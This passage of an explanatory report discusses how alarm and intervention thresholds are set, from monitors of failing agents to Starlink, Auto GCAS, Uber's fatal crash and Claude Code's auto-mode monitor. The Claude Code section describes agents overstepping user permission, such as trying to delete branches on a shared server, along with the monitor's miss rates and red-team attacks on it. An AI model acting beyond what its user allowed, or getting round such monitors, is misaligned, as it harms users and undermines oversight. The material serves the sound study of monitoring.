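The threshold C/(eL) from the first section assumes that an intervention has the same effectiveness, e, in every run that reaches it. If effectiveness varies, two runs with the same failure probability can require different actions. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two agents that both have an 82% risk of failure. A stronger model could rescue one but not the other, so the best choice is to hand the first task to the stronger model and abandon the second.

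The researchers define the intervention advantage as the expected value of intervening minus the expected value of continuing. A failure probability describes only what happens if the agent continues. To measure both values, they restored ALFWorld runs to earlier moments and tried each action: continuing, handing over to an expert program or quitting. They scored outcomes so that quitting is worth zero, and subtracted penalties for steps and handovers. Control regret is the average value lost by not taking the action that turned out best.

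In the main comparison, the versions of the monitor used the same 26 inputs, type of model and method of choosing thresholds, and differed only in what they were trained to predict.

| What the monitor learned to predict | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent will fail if it continues | 0.513 |
| The value of continuing | 0.451 |
| The intervention advantage | 0.152 |
| Whether the expert will succeed | 0.124 |
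| The value of handing over | 0.094 |

Predicting the value of handing over to the expert worked better than predicting the expert's advantage over the agent, probably because quitting was also an option. Even when the expert's advantage is large, both may do so badly that quitting is best. A monitor that separately predicted the values of handing over and of letting the agent continue had the lowest regret, 0.069.

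Recalibrating the probabilities didn't help. Among moments with a predicted failure probability above 70%, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%, and the two groups were mixed across the whole range. A standard correction, applied to a similar confidence score, reduced that score's calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left the regret at 0.318. The correction doesn't change the order of the runs, so it can't separate the two groups.

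Zhang and colleagues then tested their approach on 300 new tasks, handing a task to the language model GPT-5.4 when the monitor raised an alarm. The monitor that predicted failure handed over 48% of the tasks, and 37% of all tasks succeeded. A monitor trained on the outcomes of each action handed over 35%, and 45% succeeded. When every task was handed over, 40% succeeded. However, when the researchers scored a success as +1 and a failure as −1, the second monitor beat quitting every task at the start by only 0.03.

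The benefit also depends on the intervention. It was smaller in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, where regret fell from 0.245 to 0.169. On two sets of reasoning questions, where the intervention was to have the model check its own answer, regret fell by 0.03 or less. Replacing that check with the correct answer raised the gain on one of the two sets from 0.03 to 0.13, which suggests that the weak intervention had limited the gain there.

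This method only works if the developer can restore and replay the environment, and trying both continuing and handing over roughly doubles the work of collecting data. In a related test with four possible actions, trying alternatives at only a quarter of the possible points kept 92% of the gain. Runs on a physical robot or a live customer account can't be rewound. In those cases, an operator could instead decide at random whether to act on some of the alarms and compare the results, if the risk is acceptable.

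### When people answer the alarm

Many alarms go to a person, who may ignore them. False alarms can make people respond less often or more slowly, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 people. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant and had to decide whether to send containers back for rework when an alarm went off, while also ordering supplies. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were correct.

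In the first experiment, nobody could check whether an alarm was right. When 70% or 90% of the alarms were right, people responded to almost all of them. In the groups where half or fewer were right, 16 of 35 people ignored more than 90% of the alarms, another 16 responded to some, and only three responded to nearly all. Ignoring the alarms made sense in this game because people lost as many points for a needless response as for a missed fault. It would be a serious mistake with the warehouse robot in the first section, where acting on alarms did more good than harm even though most were false.

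In the second experiment, people could check an alarm, which took about eight seconds away from their other work. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine in ten alarms were false, people checked nearly all of them, and they made the correct decision after 98% of the alarms. Checking slowed their other work, though. Groups in which at most 50% of alarms were correct placed an average of 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Making the check take 14 seconds barely changed the pattern, but a heavier workload in the fourth experiment did change it.

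Field studies give mixed results. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, only 13% in intensive care and 1% on a general ward required action. Nurses outside the room responded more slowly to potentially critical alarms when the same patient had set off more needless ones in the previous two hours. But the study was too small to adjust for workload or severity of illness, so the nurses might have been slower because they were busier.

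*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared parts of the United States with different shares of false tornado warnings between 1986 and 2004. It found a large and statistically significant link between false alarms and casualties.

Air traffic controllers did not show the effect. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records around 497 alerts that two aircraft might come too close. Of these alerts, 47% were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to miss them. They had often acted before the alert sounded. Controllers watch the traffic themselves, so they can judge an alert against what they already see, much like the participants who could check their alarms. A person who supervises fifty software agents and hasn't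 been following any of them has much less to judge an alert against.

*Warning Systems in Risk Management* (Paté-Cornell, 1986) includes people's reactions in the choice of threshold. Its model combines the signal, people's response given their memory of earlier alerts, and the consequences of acting in the time available. Paté-Cornell's later article, *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, uses the example of a smoke alarm. People may switch it off if it is too sensitive, but if it is not sensitive enough, the fire may spread too far before anyone reacts. Missed events also reduce trust, so raising the threshold does not always make people more responsive.

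This can reverse the choice between two thresholds. Suppose the sensitive one gives the 18 right and 49 false alarms from the first section, and a stricter one gives 14 right and 10 false alarms in the same 1,000 runs. An operator who responds to every alarm acts on 18 failures with the sensitive threshold and 14 with the stricter one. But Manzey and colleagues also review earlier experiments in which most people's response rate roughly matched the share of alarms that were right. An operator who did this would respond to 27% of the alarms with the sensitive threshold and 58% with the stricter one, and so act on about 5 and 8 failures respectively. If the operator can check each alarm quickly and does so, the sensitive threshold is better again, though it requires 43 more checks.

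## How have thresholds been set for satellites, aircraft, cars and software agents?

Four systems that act on their own alarms show how operators have made these trade-offs. SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites automatically steer away from possible collisions. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls a fighter jet out of a dive when the pilot doesn't. Uber's experimental self-driving car, which killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, had a filter meant to prevent needless emergency braking. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a monitor called auto mode that can block its actions.

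| | Starlink | Auto GCAS | Uber's test car | Claude Code's auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | Probability of a collision | Time left before a pull-up would come too late | Whether someone's path will cross the car's | Whether an action is dangerous and goes beyond what the user allowed |
| Threshold | 3 in 10 million | 0.25 to 0.8 seconds | A collision that only very hard braking could prevent, followed by a one-second wait | A quick yes-or-no verdict, followed by a slower one if the answer is yes |
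| Cost of acting needlessly | Propellant and outdated forecasts | A spoiled manoeuvre and a pilot who may switch the system off | Violent braking in traffic | One retry |
| Cost of failing to act | Lost satellites and debris | Usually the pilot and the jet | Injury or death | Anything from a lost file to a deleted production database |
| Time available | Hours to days | Less than a second | 5.6 seconds from first detection, 1.2 from the alarm | No fixed limit, because the action waits for the verdict |
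| Outcome | 207,152 manoeuvres in six months | At least 12 jets and 13 pilots saved | A pedestrian died | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked, 17% of dangerous ones missed |

### Starlink moves at 3 in 10 million

SpaceX's satellites move when the calculated probability of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, according to the company's semiannual report to the US communications regulator (SpaceX, 2026). Criteria based on the predicted miss distance can also trigger a move. The industry standard that the company cites is 1 in 10,000, more than 300 times as high.

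| Half-year | Manoeuvres | Change |
|---|---|---|
| June to November 2024 | 50,666 | – |
| December 2024 to May 2025 | 144,404 | +185% |
| June to November 2025 | 148,696 | +3% |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | 207,152 | +39% |

The sudden jump suggests that SpaceX lowered the threshold around the end of 2024. Fleet growth can't explain the jump, because the fleet would have had to nearly triple in six months. For the latest half-year, SpaceX gives annual rates of about 36 manoeuvres per first-generation satellite and 46 per second-generation satellite. Together with the totals, these rates imply a fleet of about 9,800 satellites and an average of 42 manoeuvres per satellite per year. In late 2024 Starlink had more than 6,000 satellites, so the average then was at most 17. Since then the fleet has grown by a factor of at most 1.6, and manoeuvres per satellite by a factor of at least 2.5.

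The lower threshold probably accounts for most of the second factor, but busier orbits also contributed. Ten other satellites caused 13,541 of the latest manoeuvres. The 39% rise in the latest half-year came long after the jump, so it probably reflects growth in the fleet and in the traffic around it.

If a manoeuvre always prevents the collision, the first section's cost rule sets the threshold at C/L. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 then implies that a collision costs as much as 10,000 manoeuvres, and Starlink's threshold implies 3.3 million. Starlink has reasons for a higher ratio. At the European Space Agency, several teams typically start preparing a manoeuvre when the collision probability exceeds 1 in 10,000 (Oktenli, 2026, *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver*). Starlink has automated that work, which lowers the cost of each manoeuvre, although SpaceX says the cost is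 still considerable. Debris from a collision could also threaten thousands of Starlink's other satellites, so the company's loss would exceed the value of one satellite.

Small risks add up in a large fleet, which is another common argument for a lower threshold. If each of 10,000 satellites ignores one encounter a year with a collision probability just below 1 in 10,000, the fleet can expect about one collision a year. At Starlink's threshold, it can expect about one every 330 years. But fleet size alone doesn't change the cost rule, because a fleet with 10,000 times as many encounters also makes 10,000 times as many manoeuvres. Size justifies a lower threshold only if it makes each manoeuvre cheaper or each collision more costly.

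Nearly all of Starlink's manoeuvres are unnecessary. If the collision probability had been exactly at the threshold of 3 in 10 million before each of the 207,152 manoeuvres, they would have prevented an average of 0.06 collisions, or one every eight years at that rate. The true number is probably higher, since many encounters would have been well above the threshold. Each satellite makes about half of the 75 to 90 manoeuvres a year that Hejduk and Snow considered more than most operators could or would carry out.

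The low threshold also makes the alarm less vulnerable to probability dilution, where poor tracking data lower the calculated probability of a collision. For two objects with a combined radius of 10 metres, an alarm set at 1 in 10,000 can't sound once the tracking error exceeds about 700 metres, even if the forecast shows a direct hit. An alarm set at 3 in 10 million can still sound with an error of up to about 13 kilometres. This matters because, according to SpaceX, many operators publish no forecasts for their satellites and others publish forecasts with unrealistic error estimates.

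### Should a probability be enough to move a satellite?

Oktenli objects to software that turns a calculated collision probability directly into permission to move, but doesn't argue that Starlink moves too often. A manoeuvre uses propellant, interrupts the satellite's work, changes its later encounters and may surprise another operator. Two encounters with the same probability may therefore call for different actions, for instance if one involves a crewed spacecraft, old tracking data or a satellite that is nearly out of fuel.

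The cost rule supports this part of the objection, because C, e and L differ from one encounter to the next. If both satellites can steer, each may spoil the other's manoeuvre, which lowers e. To avoid this, SpaceX agrees in advance with other operators who moves when. The operator of a satellite passing through Starlink's orbits usually takes responsibility well before the encounter, and Starlink takes over closer to it. If the other operator has not acted by then, the Starlink satellite can still move.

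Oktenli proposes that operators authorise small, reversible moves in advance and require stronger evidence, coordination or a person's approval for larger ones. Oktenli also proposes reducing the software's authority as the data get worse. This is harder to defend for satellites, because dilution can already prevent an alarm, and a rule that also withheld permission to move would make a missed collision more likely. But Oktenli allows the software to request new observations or carry out the safest response the operator has authorised for poor data. For a robotic satellite with plenty of fuel, that response could well be a small move.

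### Auto GCAS waits until the last second

Fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose, so an aircraft that pulled up at every small risk would be useless to them. But flying into the ground causes 75% of pilot deaths in the F-16, according to Air Force Magazine, often because the pilot has become disoriented or lost consciousness. Engineers had given the F-16 six warning systems, yet the accident rate per flight hour hadn't changed. Unconscious pilots couldn't respond to the warnings, and conscious pilots ignored the systems or switched them off because the warnings came too early. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) had already identified needless warnings as the main weakness of this technology.

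Auto GCAS takes control instead of warning the pilot. Its designers followed three principles, which *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. The design paper *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. This order suits a system meant to save lives because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and it protects them only while it is on.

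To find out what pilots would count as a nuisance, the developers asked them to fly towards the ground in various conditions and pull up when they reached their comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Earlier systems had used height above the ground as the criterion. The new one used time, because a fixed height gives a pilot far less time in a steep, fast dive than in a shallow one. The "nuisance budget" is the time between the moment a pull-up stops being a nuisance and the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground.

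According to Air Force Magazine, pilots didn't want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds. The developers set Auto GCAS to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain. Two arrows on the pilot's display move towards each other as that moment approaches. The system then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

An alert pilot would normally pull up with about 1.5 seconds left, so if a jet is still diving with 0.8 seconds left, its pilot probably can't see the danger or can't respond. Triggering this late therefore removes most of the false alarms. It reduces effectiveness only slightly, because the computer reacts almost instantly. A warning at the same moment would be useless, since a person could not respond in time.

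Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Both pages are undated, so the current total may be higher. The F-35 now has the system too, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will add it to two more types of jet.

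The designers aimed to prevent 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened before. The count of saves doesn't show whether they succeeded, because it leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who said they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. That is encouraging, but test pilots know the system far better than most of its users do.

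### A later trigger does not suit every aircraft

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) proposes how regulators could approve a similar system for light aircraft. This system should also wait as long as possible before intervening, but civil autopilots generally pull up at less than twice the force of gravity, so they need more room than a fighter jet.

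LeClair and colleagues base their time limits partly on US Air Force flight tests. In those tests, a dive counts as high-risk once the pilot has less than 2.5 seconds left to react, and a trusted automatic recovery system is required when less than 1.5 seconds remain. For a disoriented civilian pilot, they consider it acceptable to intervene 4 to 10 seconds before it is too late. The pilot is already in serious danger by then, so the intervention would rarely be a nuisance.

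They suggest a limit of one nuisance activation per 1,000 flight hours when cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountainous ground. For continuous flight at the lowest permitted clearance, they would accept up to one per ten hours. An activation that puts a safe aircraft at risk of a collision is more serious, so they suggest limits of one per 10,000 hours near airports and one per 100,000 hours en route.

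Whether the system helps overall depends on the risk ratio:

risk ratio = risk of a collision with the system / risk of a collision without it

The numerator includes both the collisions that the system fails to prevent and those it causes. A ratio below 1 means that the system prevents more collisions than it causes. By this measure, an imperfect system can still be worth having, because the aircraft would probably have crashed without it.

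LeClair and colleagues describe low nuisance rates in their own flight tests, but these covered only 61.3 hours. By the rule of three, even if no nuisance activations had occurred in that time, the tests would show with 95% confidence only that they happen less than about once every 20 hours. Supporting a limit of one per 1,000 hours would take 3,000 hours without a nuisance activation.

### The one-second wait in Tempe

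Uber's developers also worried about false alarms, because a mistaken detection could have made the car brake hard and stop dangerously in traffic. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, they used a method Uber called action suppression. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the human operator took over.

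On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car's records give this timeline:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle. The car is travelling at 44 mph. |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between "vehicle" and "other". The software predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane. |
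| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path. |
| 1.5 | She is an unknown object partly in the car's lane. The software plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | She is a bicycle directly in the car's path, and steering around her is no longer possible. The one-second wait begins. |
| 0.2 | The wait ends. An alert sounds and the car starts to slow gently. |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel, with the car at 39 mph. |

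The software discarded the record of the woman's movements every time it changed her classification, so it kept treating her as a new object with no known direction while she walked across the road. The operator, who was supposed to be the main safeguard, was streaming a television show on a phone. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one.

Apart from these errors, the filter had a serious flaw. The software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking at more than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. After the one-second wait, it would brake hard only if braking within those same limits could prevent the collision. Unless the danger had eased, the delay could only make that less likely. If a collision was unavoidable, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, because its designers had not allowed maximum braking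 just to reduce the force of an impact.

Removing the wait alone would probably not have prevented the crash. Based on its recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the wait began. Immediate braking within the software's limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to only 30–35 mph, because the braking force had to build up gradually. If the software had detected the danger 2.5 seconds before impact, the car could have stopped in time within the same limits. The faulty predictions therefore contributed more to the crash than the false-alarm filter did, although the filter removed the remaining chance to slow down.

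The wait also left a person to decide in little more than a second, with no alert when the wait began. Under the flight-test rule above, a decision that must be made this quickly calls for an automatic system. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history and to brake as hard as its limits allowed, even when braking could only soften an impact.

Regulators have since begun to test for needless braking. The US standard for automatic emergency braking, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration adopted in 2024, includes two such tests. A car has to drive over a steel plate in the road in one test, and between two parked cars in the other, without adding braking of 0.25 g (a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity) or more. The tests cover two known causes of needless braking but don't measure how often it happens in ordinary traffic.

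### Claude Code's monitor accepts more misses

Claude Code can run commands on a user's computer, and by default it used to ask for permission first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests and that many stopped paying close attention. Some turned the requests off. Auto mode lets another language model decide instead.

The monitor mainly checks for overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user allowed while trying to help. In one real case, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and the agent tried to delete branches on a shared server. The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

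A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no verdict and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model examines the same information again and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
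|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions. If 9 of those were misses, the exact 95% interval is about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

These are rates per action, so false alarms build up over a session. If errors were independent, a session with 100 checked actions would have a 33% chance of at least one needless block. With the fast filter alone, it would have eight or nine on average. Anthropic considers the lower rate tolerable because a needless block doesn't end the session. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the monitor hands the decision to a person, or ends the session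 if nobody is there.

The second stage is worthwhile only if a missed danger isn't too much worse than a needless block. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 100,000 actions the second stage avoids about 8,100 needless blocks but misses about ten more overeager actions. It reduces the total harm if a miss does less harm than about 780 needless blocks. If only one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the limit is about 7,800. Losing an unimportant file would fall well within either limit, but deleting a company's production database might not.

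Anthropic justifies the 17% by comparing the monitor with what users would otherwise do. The monitor is clearly better than turning off all permission requests, but it may be worse than carefully checking every one.

### Comparing the monitor with real users

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) supports the decision with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

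This is good evidence that routine approval is a weak safeguard, but the difference may be smaller in real work because the testers weren't protecting their own projects. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of this difference may come from differences in their tasks.

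The error rates also depend on the test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the monitor with artificial cases. The monitor missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test that varied how risky and far-reaching the requested changes were. In that test, auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the user's permission and blocked 22 of 111 that didn't. This second-hand account deserves less weight than the original data, but it suggests that the monitor can do far worse on unclear requests than Anthropic's headline figures imply.

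### How the cost of acting shapes the threshold

Starlink and Claude Code can intervene on weak evidence because a needless intervention does little harm and the work can continue, since a satellite can move again and an agent can try another command. Their thresholds still differ in strictness. SpaceX accepts a vast number of needless manoeuvres to avoid a very rare collision. Anthropic added a second check to interrupt users less often, although it lets more dangerous actions through.

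Pulling up a jet or braking hard in traffic is far more disruptive, so the operator can require a higher failure probability before acting or wait for better evidence. Waiting helps only if the intervention will still work afterwards. Auto GCAS keeps at least a quarter of a second in reserve, while Uber's one-second wait began when the permitted braking was already too weak to prevent a collision.

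A system can also have several interventions, each with its own threshold. Uber's car could have alerted the operator or braked gently while it was still checking the hazard, and braked hard only on stronger evidence. The operator might have ignored the alerts if there were too many, as the previous section explained, but gentle braking would not have required the operator's attention.

Claude Code already treats actions differently based on how easy they are to undo. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check, because users can review and reverse those edits. The monitor checks commands that could do more damage. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions.

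## How should a threshold respond when conditions change?

A threshold fitted to recorded runs keeps its false-alarm guarantee only while new runs resemble the recorded ones. Suppose a warehouse installs dimmer lamps, and the monitor scores every run higher in dim light. The false-alarm rate could then rise from 5% to 30%, even if the robot fails no more often than before.

A threshold based on costs has a different weakness. The formula C/(eL) does not include the failure rate, so the threshold changes only when the costs or the intervention's effectiveness change. A change in the failure rate has to be reflected in the estimate of risk instead. If the warehouse robot's failure rate rises from 2% to 10%, a calibrated estimate is above the 2.5% threshold before the robot moves, but a monitor that still uses the old 2% base rate would let it start.

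### Harmful and harmless changes

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) measured how a simulated robot arm's failure rate responded to changes in its surroundings. A small model called SmolVLA controlled the arm, turning camera images and written instructions into movements.

| Condition | Failure rate on long tasks | Failure rate on short tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 26% | 17% |
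| Walls in another colour | 27% | 17% |
| Dimmer light | 40% | 38% |
| Objects in another colour | 47% | 39% |
| Dimmer light and recoloured objects | 62% | 78% |

The researchers chose the wall colours because these colours barely affected the failure rate. On the short tasks, the two harmful changes together raised the failure rate by 61 percentage points, more than the 43-point sum of their separate increases.

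People are poor judges of which changes are harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, trained an image classifier on clean handwritten digits and then distorted the digits in several ways. Shifting the digits looks like the mildest distortion to people, but it was the only one that consistently harmed the classifier. In a test with photographs, only the heaviest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful.

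An alarm that sounds at any change would often lead an operator to retrain a system that still works. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, a standard test for any change produced similar evidence of change during a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one. The test also missed a harmful change that was present from the first observation, because all the data it was given looked alike.

### An alarm for the whole deployment

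Podkopaev and Ramdas instead test whether the error rate has risen by more than the operator can tolerate. Before deployment, the operator calculates an upper bound on the original error rate from recorded cases. During deployment, the operator keeps updating a lower bound on the current rate, using a confidence sequence so that the bound holds at every check. The rule is

alarm when lower bound on the current rate > upper bound on the original rate + tolerance

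The "error" can be any loss between 0 and 1, such as a failed run or a false alarm by the monitor.

A false alarm is one raised while the current rate is within the tolerance of the original rate. If both bounds are correct, the lower bound is at most the current rate, and the alarm threshold is at least the original rate plus the tolerance. The lower bound then can't exceed the threshold while the current rate is within the tolerance, so a false alarm requires at least one bound to be wrong. If the upper bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong and the lower bound has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

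Suppose a delivery robot failed in 100 of 1,000 test runs and the operator tolerates an increase of 5 percentage points. The exact upper bound on the original failure rate is 12.0%, so the alarm threshold is 17.0%. If the robot now fails in 25% of its runs, the lower bound on its current failure rate passes 17.0% after about 320 runs. (This uses the likelihood-ratio method from the section on repeated checks.) If it fails in 20%, the alarm takes about 2,500 runs because the new rate is only 3 points above the threshold. More test runs before deployment would lower the threshold and shorten both delays.

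This alarm has a different purpose from one that stops a single run. In the first case, about 80 runs have already failed by the time it sounds. It signals that the robot needs retraining, the monitor needs new calibration runs, or the robot should leave service. The operator still needs a monitor within each run to limit the damage while this evidence builds up.

The rule also reacts slowly to a late change, because it tracks the average failure rate since deployment began. If the robot completes 1,000 runs at the old 10% failure rate and then starts failing 25% of the time, the average doesn't exceed 15% until 500 runs later, and doesn't reach the alarm threshold until almost 900 runs after the change. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every observation, much as CUSUM does. The guarantee then becomes an average of at least 1/δ observations before a false alarm, where δ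 is the error probability of each test. With δ at 5%, that is only 20 observations, so an operator would need a far smaller δ.

### When few outcomes are known

To apply the two-bound rule, operators need to know which runs failed. A robot may report a delivery as complete without detecting that the parcel is damaged, and checking every parcel by hand is expensive.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the true outcomes with a second model's estimates of the size of the first model's error in each case. These estimates are often poor, so the method uses them only to flag cases that probably have large errors. The operator uses labelled data to set the cut-off so that few flags are wrong.

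Suppose the second model correctly flags 9% of the labelled cases as large errors and wrongly flags another 1%. If it flags 18% of cases after deployment, the method subtracts 1 percentage point for wrong flags, for an estimate of about 17% correctly flagged large errors, up from 9%. It then applies the two-bound rule to these shares, with margins for limited data.

The false-alarm guarantee requires that the share of wrongly flagged cases doesn't grow after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues found that it did grow in about half of their tests, though often by less than one percentage point. The guarantee doesn't cover missed changes, which are likely when the cause doesn't show up in the second model's input. In one set of Jadhav and colleagues' tasks, worn gripper fingers raised the failure rate from 12% to 38%, but the wear didn't show in the camera image.

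In their main comparison, Amoukou and colleagues removed certain groups from the training data and gradually brought them back after deployment. Their method detected 83% of harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. Putting the estimated errors straight into the two-bound rule detected 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false. But the researchers judged each method against a version of itself that knew the true errors. Of the 7,273 changes, that version of their own method classed 2,971 as harmful, while that version of the two-bound rule classed only 1,218 as harmful. When more changes count as harmful, a larger share of alarms is correct. If the reported averages applied to all the changes together, the two methods would have raised alarms on about 7% and 9% of harmless changes, a much smaller difference than the one between 11% and 41%.

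A test on US census data used the same definition of harm for both methods. Models trained on 2014 data from one state predicted people's incomes in other states and years. The new method detected 48% of the harmful changes, and 2% of its alarms were false. The direct substitution detected only 1% of the harmful changes.

An operator who can check a few outcomes doesn't need the assumption about wrong flags. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let a model label most cases and use a small number of true labels to correct its errors:

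estimated rate = rate by the model's labels + (true rate − rate by the model's labels, both on the checked cases)

Suppose a language model reviews 1,500 deliveries and classifies 12% as failures. People check another 100 and find 16 failures, while the model flags 11 of the same 100. The model's rate was 5 percentage points too low in that sample, so we add 5 points to the 12% and estimate a failure rate of 17%. This method is right on average, however inaccurate the model is, provided the checked deliveries are a random sample.

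A good model makes the estimate more precise. If the model missed 6 of the 16 failures and reported one that hadn't happened, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points, compared with 3.7 for the 100 checked deliveries alone. Without the model, people would have to check about 180 deliveries to get the same precision. The method can also give the model's labels less weight when they have recently been unreliable.

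The improvement in warning time was modest. In one test, noise gradually degraded the images that a classifier received, and the method had one true label and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 600. The method raised the alarm at about step 760, the two-bound rule using only the true labels raised it at about step 800, and a label-free method never raised it. In another test, a language model began to receive harder questions. Its error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. These tests allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. A stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

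### Moving the threshold after every run

Jadhav and colleagues' monitor adjusts itself after every run, without waiting for proof that conditions have changed. The only feedback it uses is whether the run succeeded. A neural network, trained before deployment and then kept fixed, processes the robot controller's internal signals. The monitor refits only the last layer, which turns the network's output into a risk score, and pulls that layer towards its original values so that a few unusual runs can't change it too much.

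The alarm threshold moves separately, and only after successful runs:

new threshold = old threshold + 0.05 × (1 if there was an alarm, otherwise 0, minus 0.1)

A false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These movements balance when one successful run in ten has a false alarm, which is the budgeted rate. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can never move more than about 1.05 from its starting value. After N successes, the false-alarm rate so far must therefore be within 1.05/(0.05N), or 21/N, of 10%. This limit holds however conditions change, but it applies only to the average since deployment. It allows a deviation of 21 percentage points after 100 successes and about 2 after 1,000.

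In simulated tests with unannounced changes, the monitor that updated both its threshold and its last layer had false-alarm rates between 8.2% and 8.9% across the sets of tasks. SAFE, an earlier robot monitor with a fixed threshold band, had rates between 8.2% and 23.2%. The moving threshold accounts for most of this stability, since false-alarm rates after a change were still between 9% and 12% when the threshold moved but the last layer was fixed. Refitting the last layer mainly improved detection. From the 21st run after a change, the updated monitor raised an alarm in 80% to 97% of failing runs, compared with 39% to 90% for the version with the fixed layer. These figures count alarms raised at any time before the end of a run, and many came late.

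The rule did much worse when the light and the objects changed together, with false-alarm rates between 19% and 37%. Each condition lasted 60 runs, and 45% to 78% of them failed, so in the worst case the rule had only about 13 successes to use in adjusting the threshold. Refitting may also have contributed, since the version with the fixed layer had lower rates, between 14% and 28%. An operator can't rely on the 10% budget during the kind of change that causes the most failures.

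Updating the threshold after every run, rather than only after successes, provides more data when successes are scarce, but it holds the alarm rate at 10% of all runs instead of 10% of successful runs. If a third of runs fail, correct alarms alone could exceed that limit, so the threshold rises until most failures go undetected. When Jadhav and colleagues tried this, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.5%, but the monitor flagged only 29% of failures, compared with 94% when only successes moved the threshold. With a failure rate of 33%, these figures amount to alarms in about 10% of all runs, which is consistent with this explanation.

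No threshold can help if failing runs no longer score higher than successful ones. On recorded runs of real robot arms, the researchers switched the task without signaling the change to the monitor. After the switch, a monitor left unchanged ranked a random failing run above a successful one 54% of the time, close to guessing, while one that was updated did so 66% of the time. The two performed equally well over the first ten runs after a switch, but by runs 21 to 30 the updated monitor was ahead by 71% to 51%. Before the switch, when there was nothing new to learn, updating lowered the figure from 62% to 56%. The real-robot tests had too few calibration runs to measure a 10% false-alarm rate.

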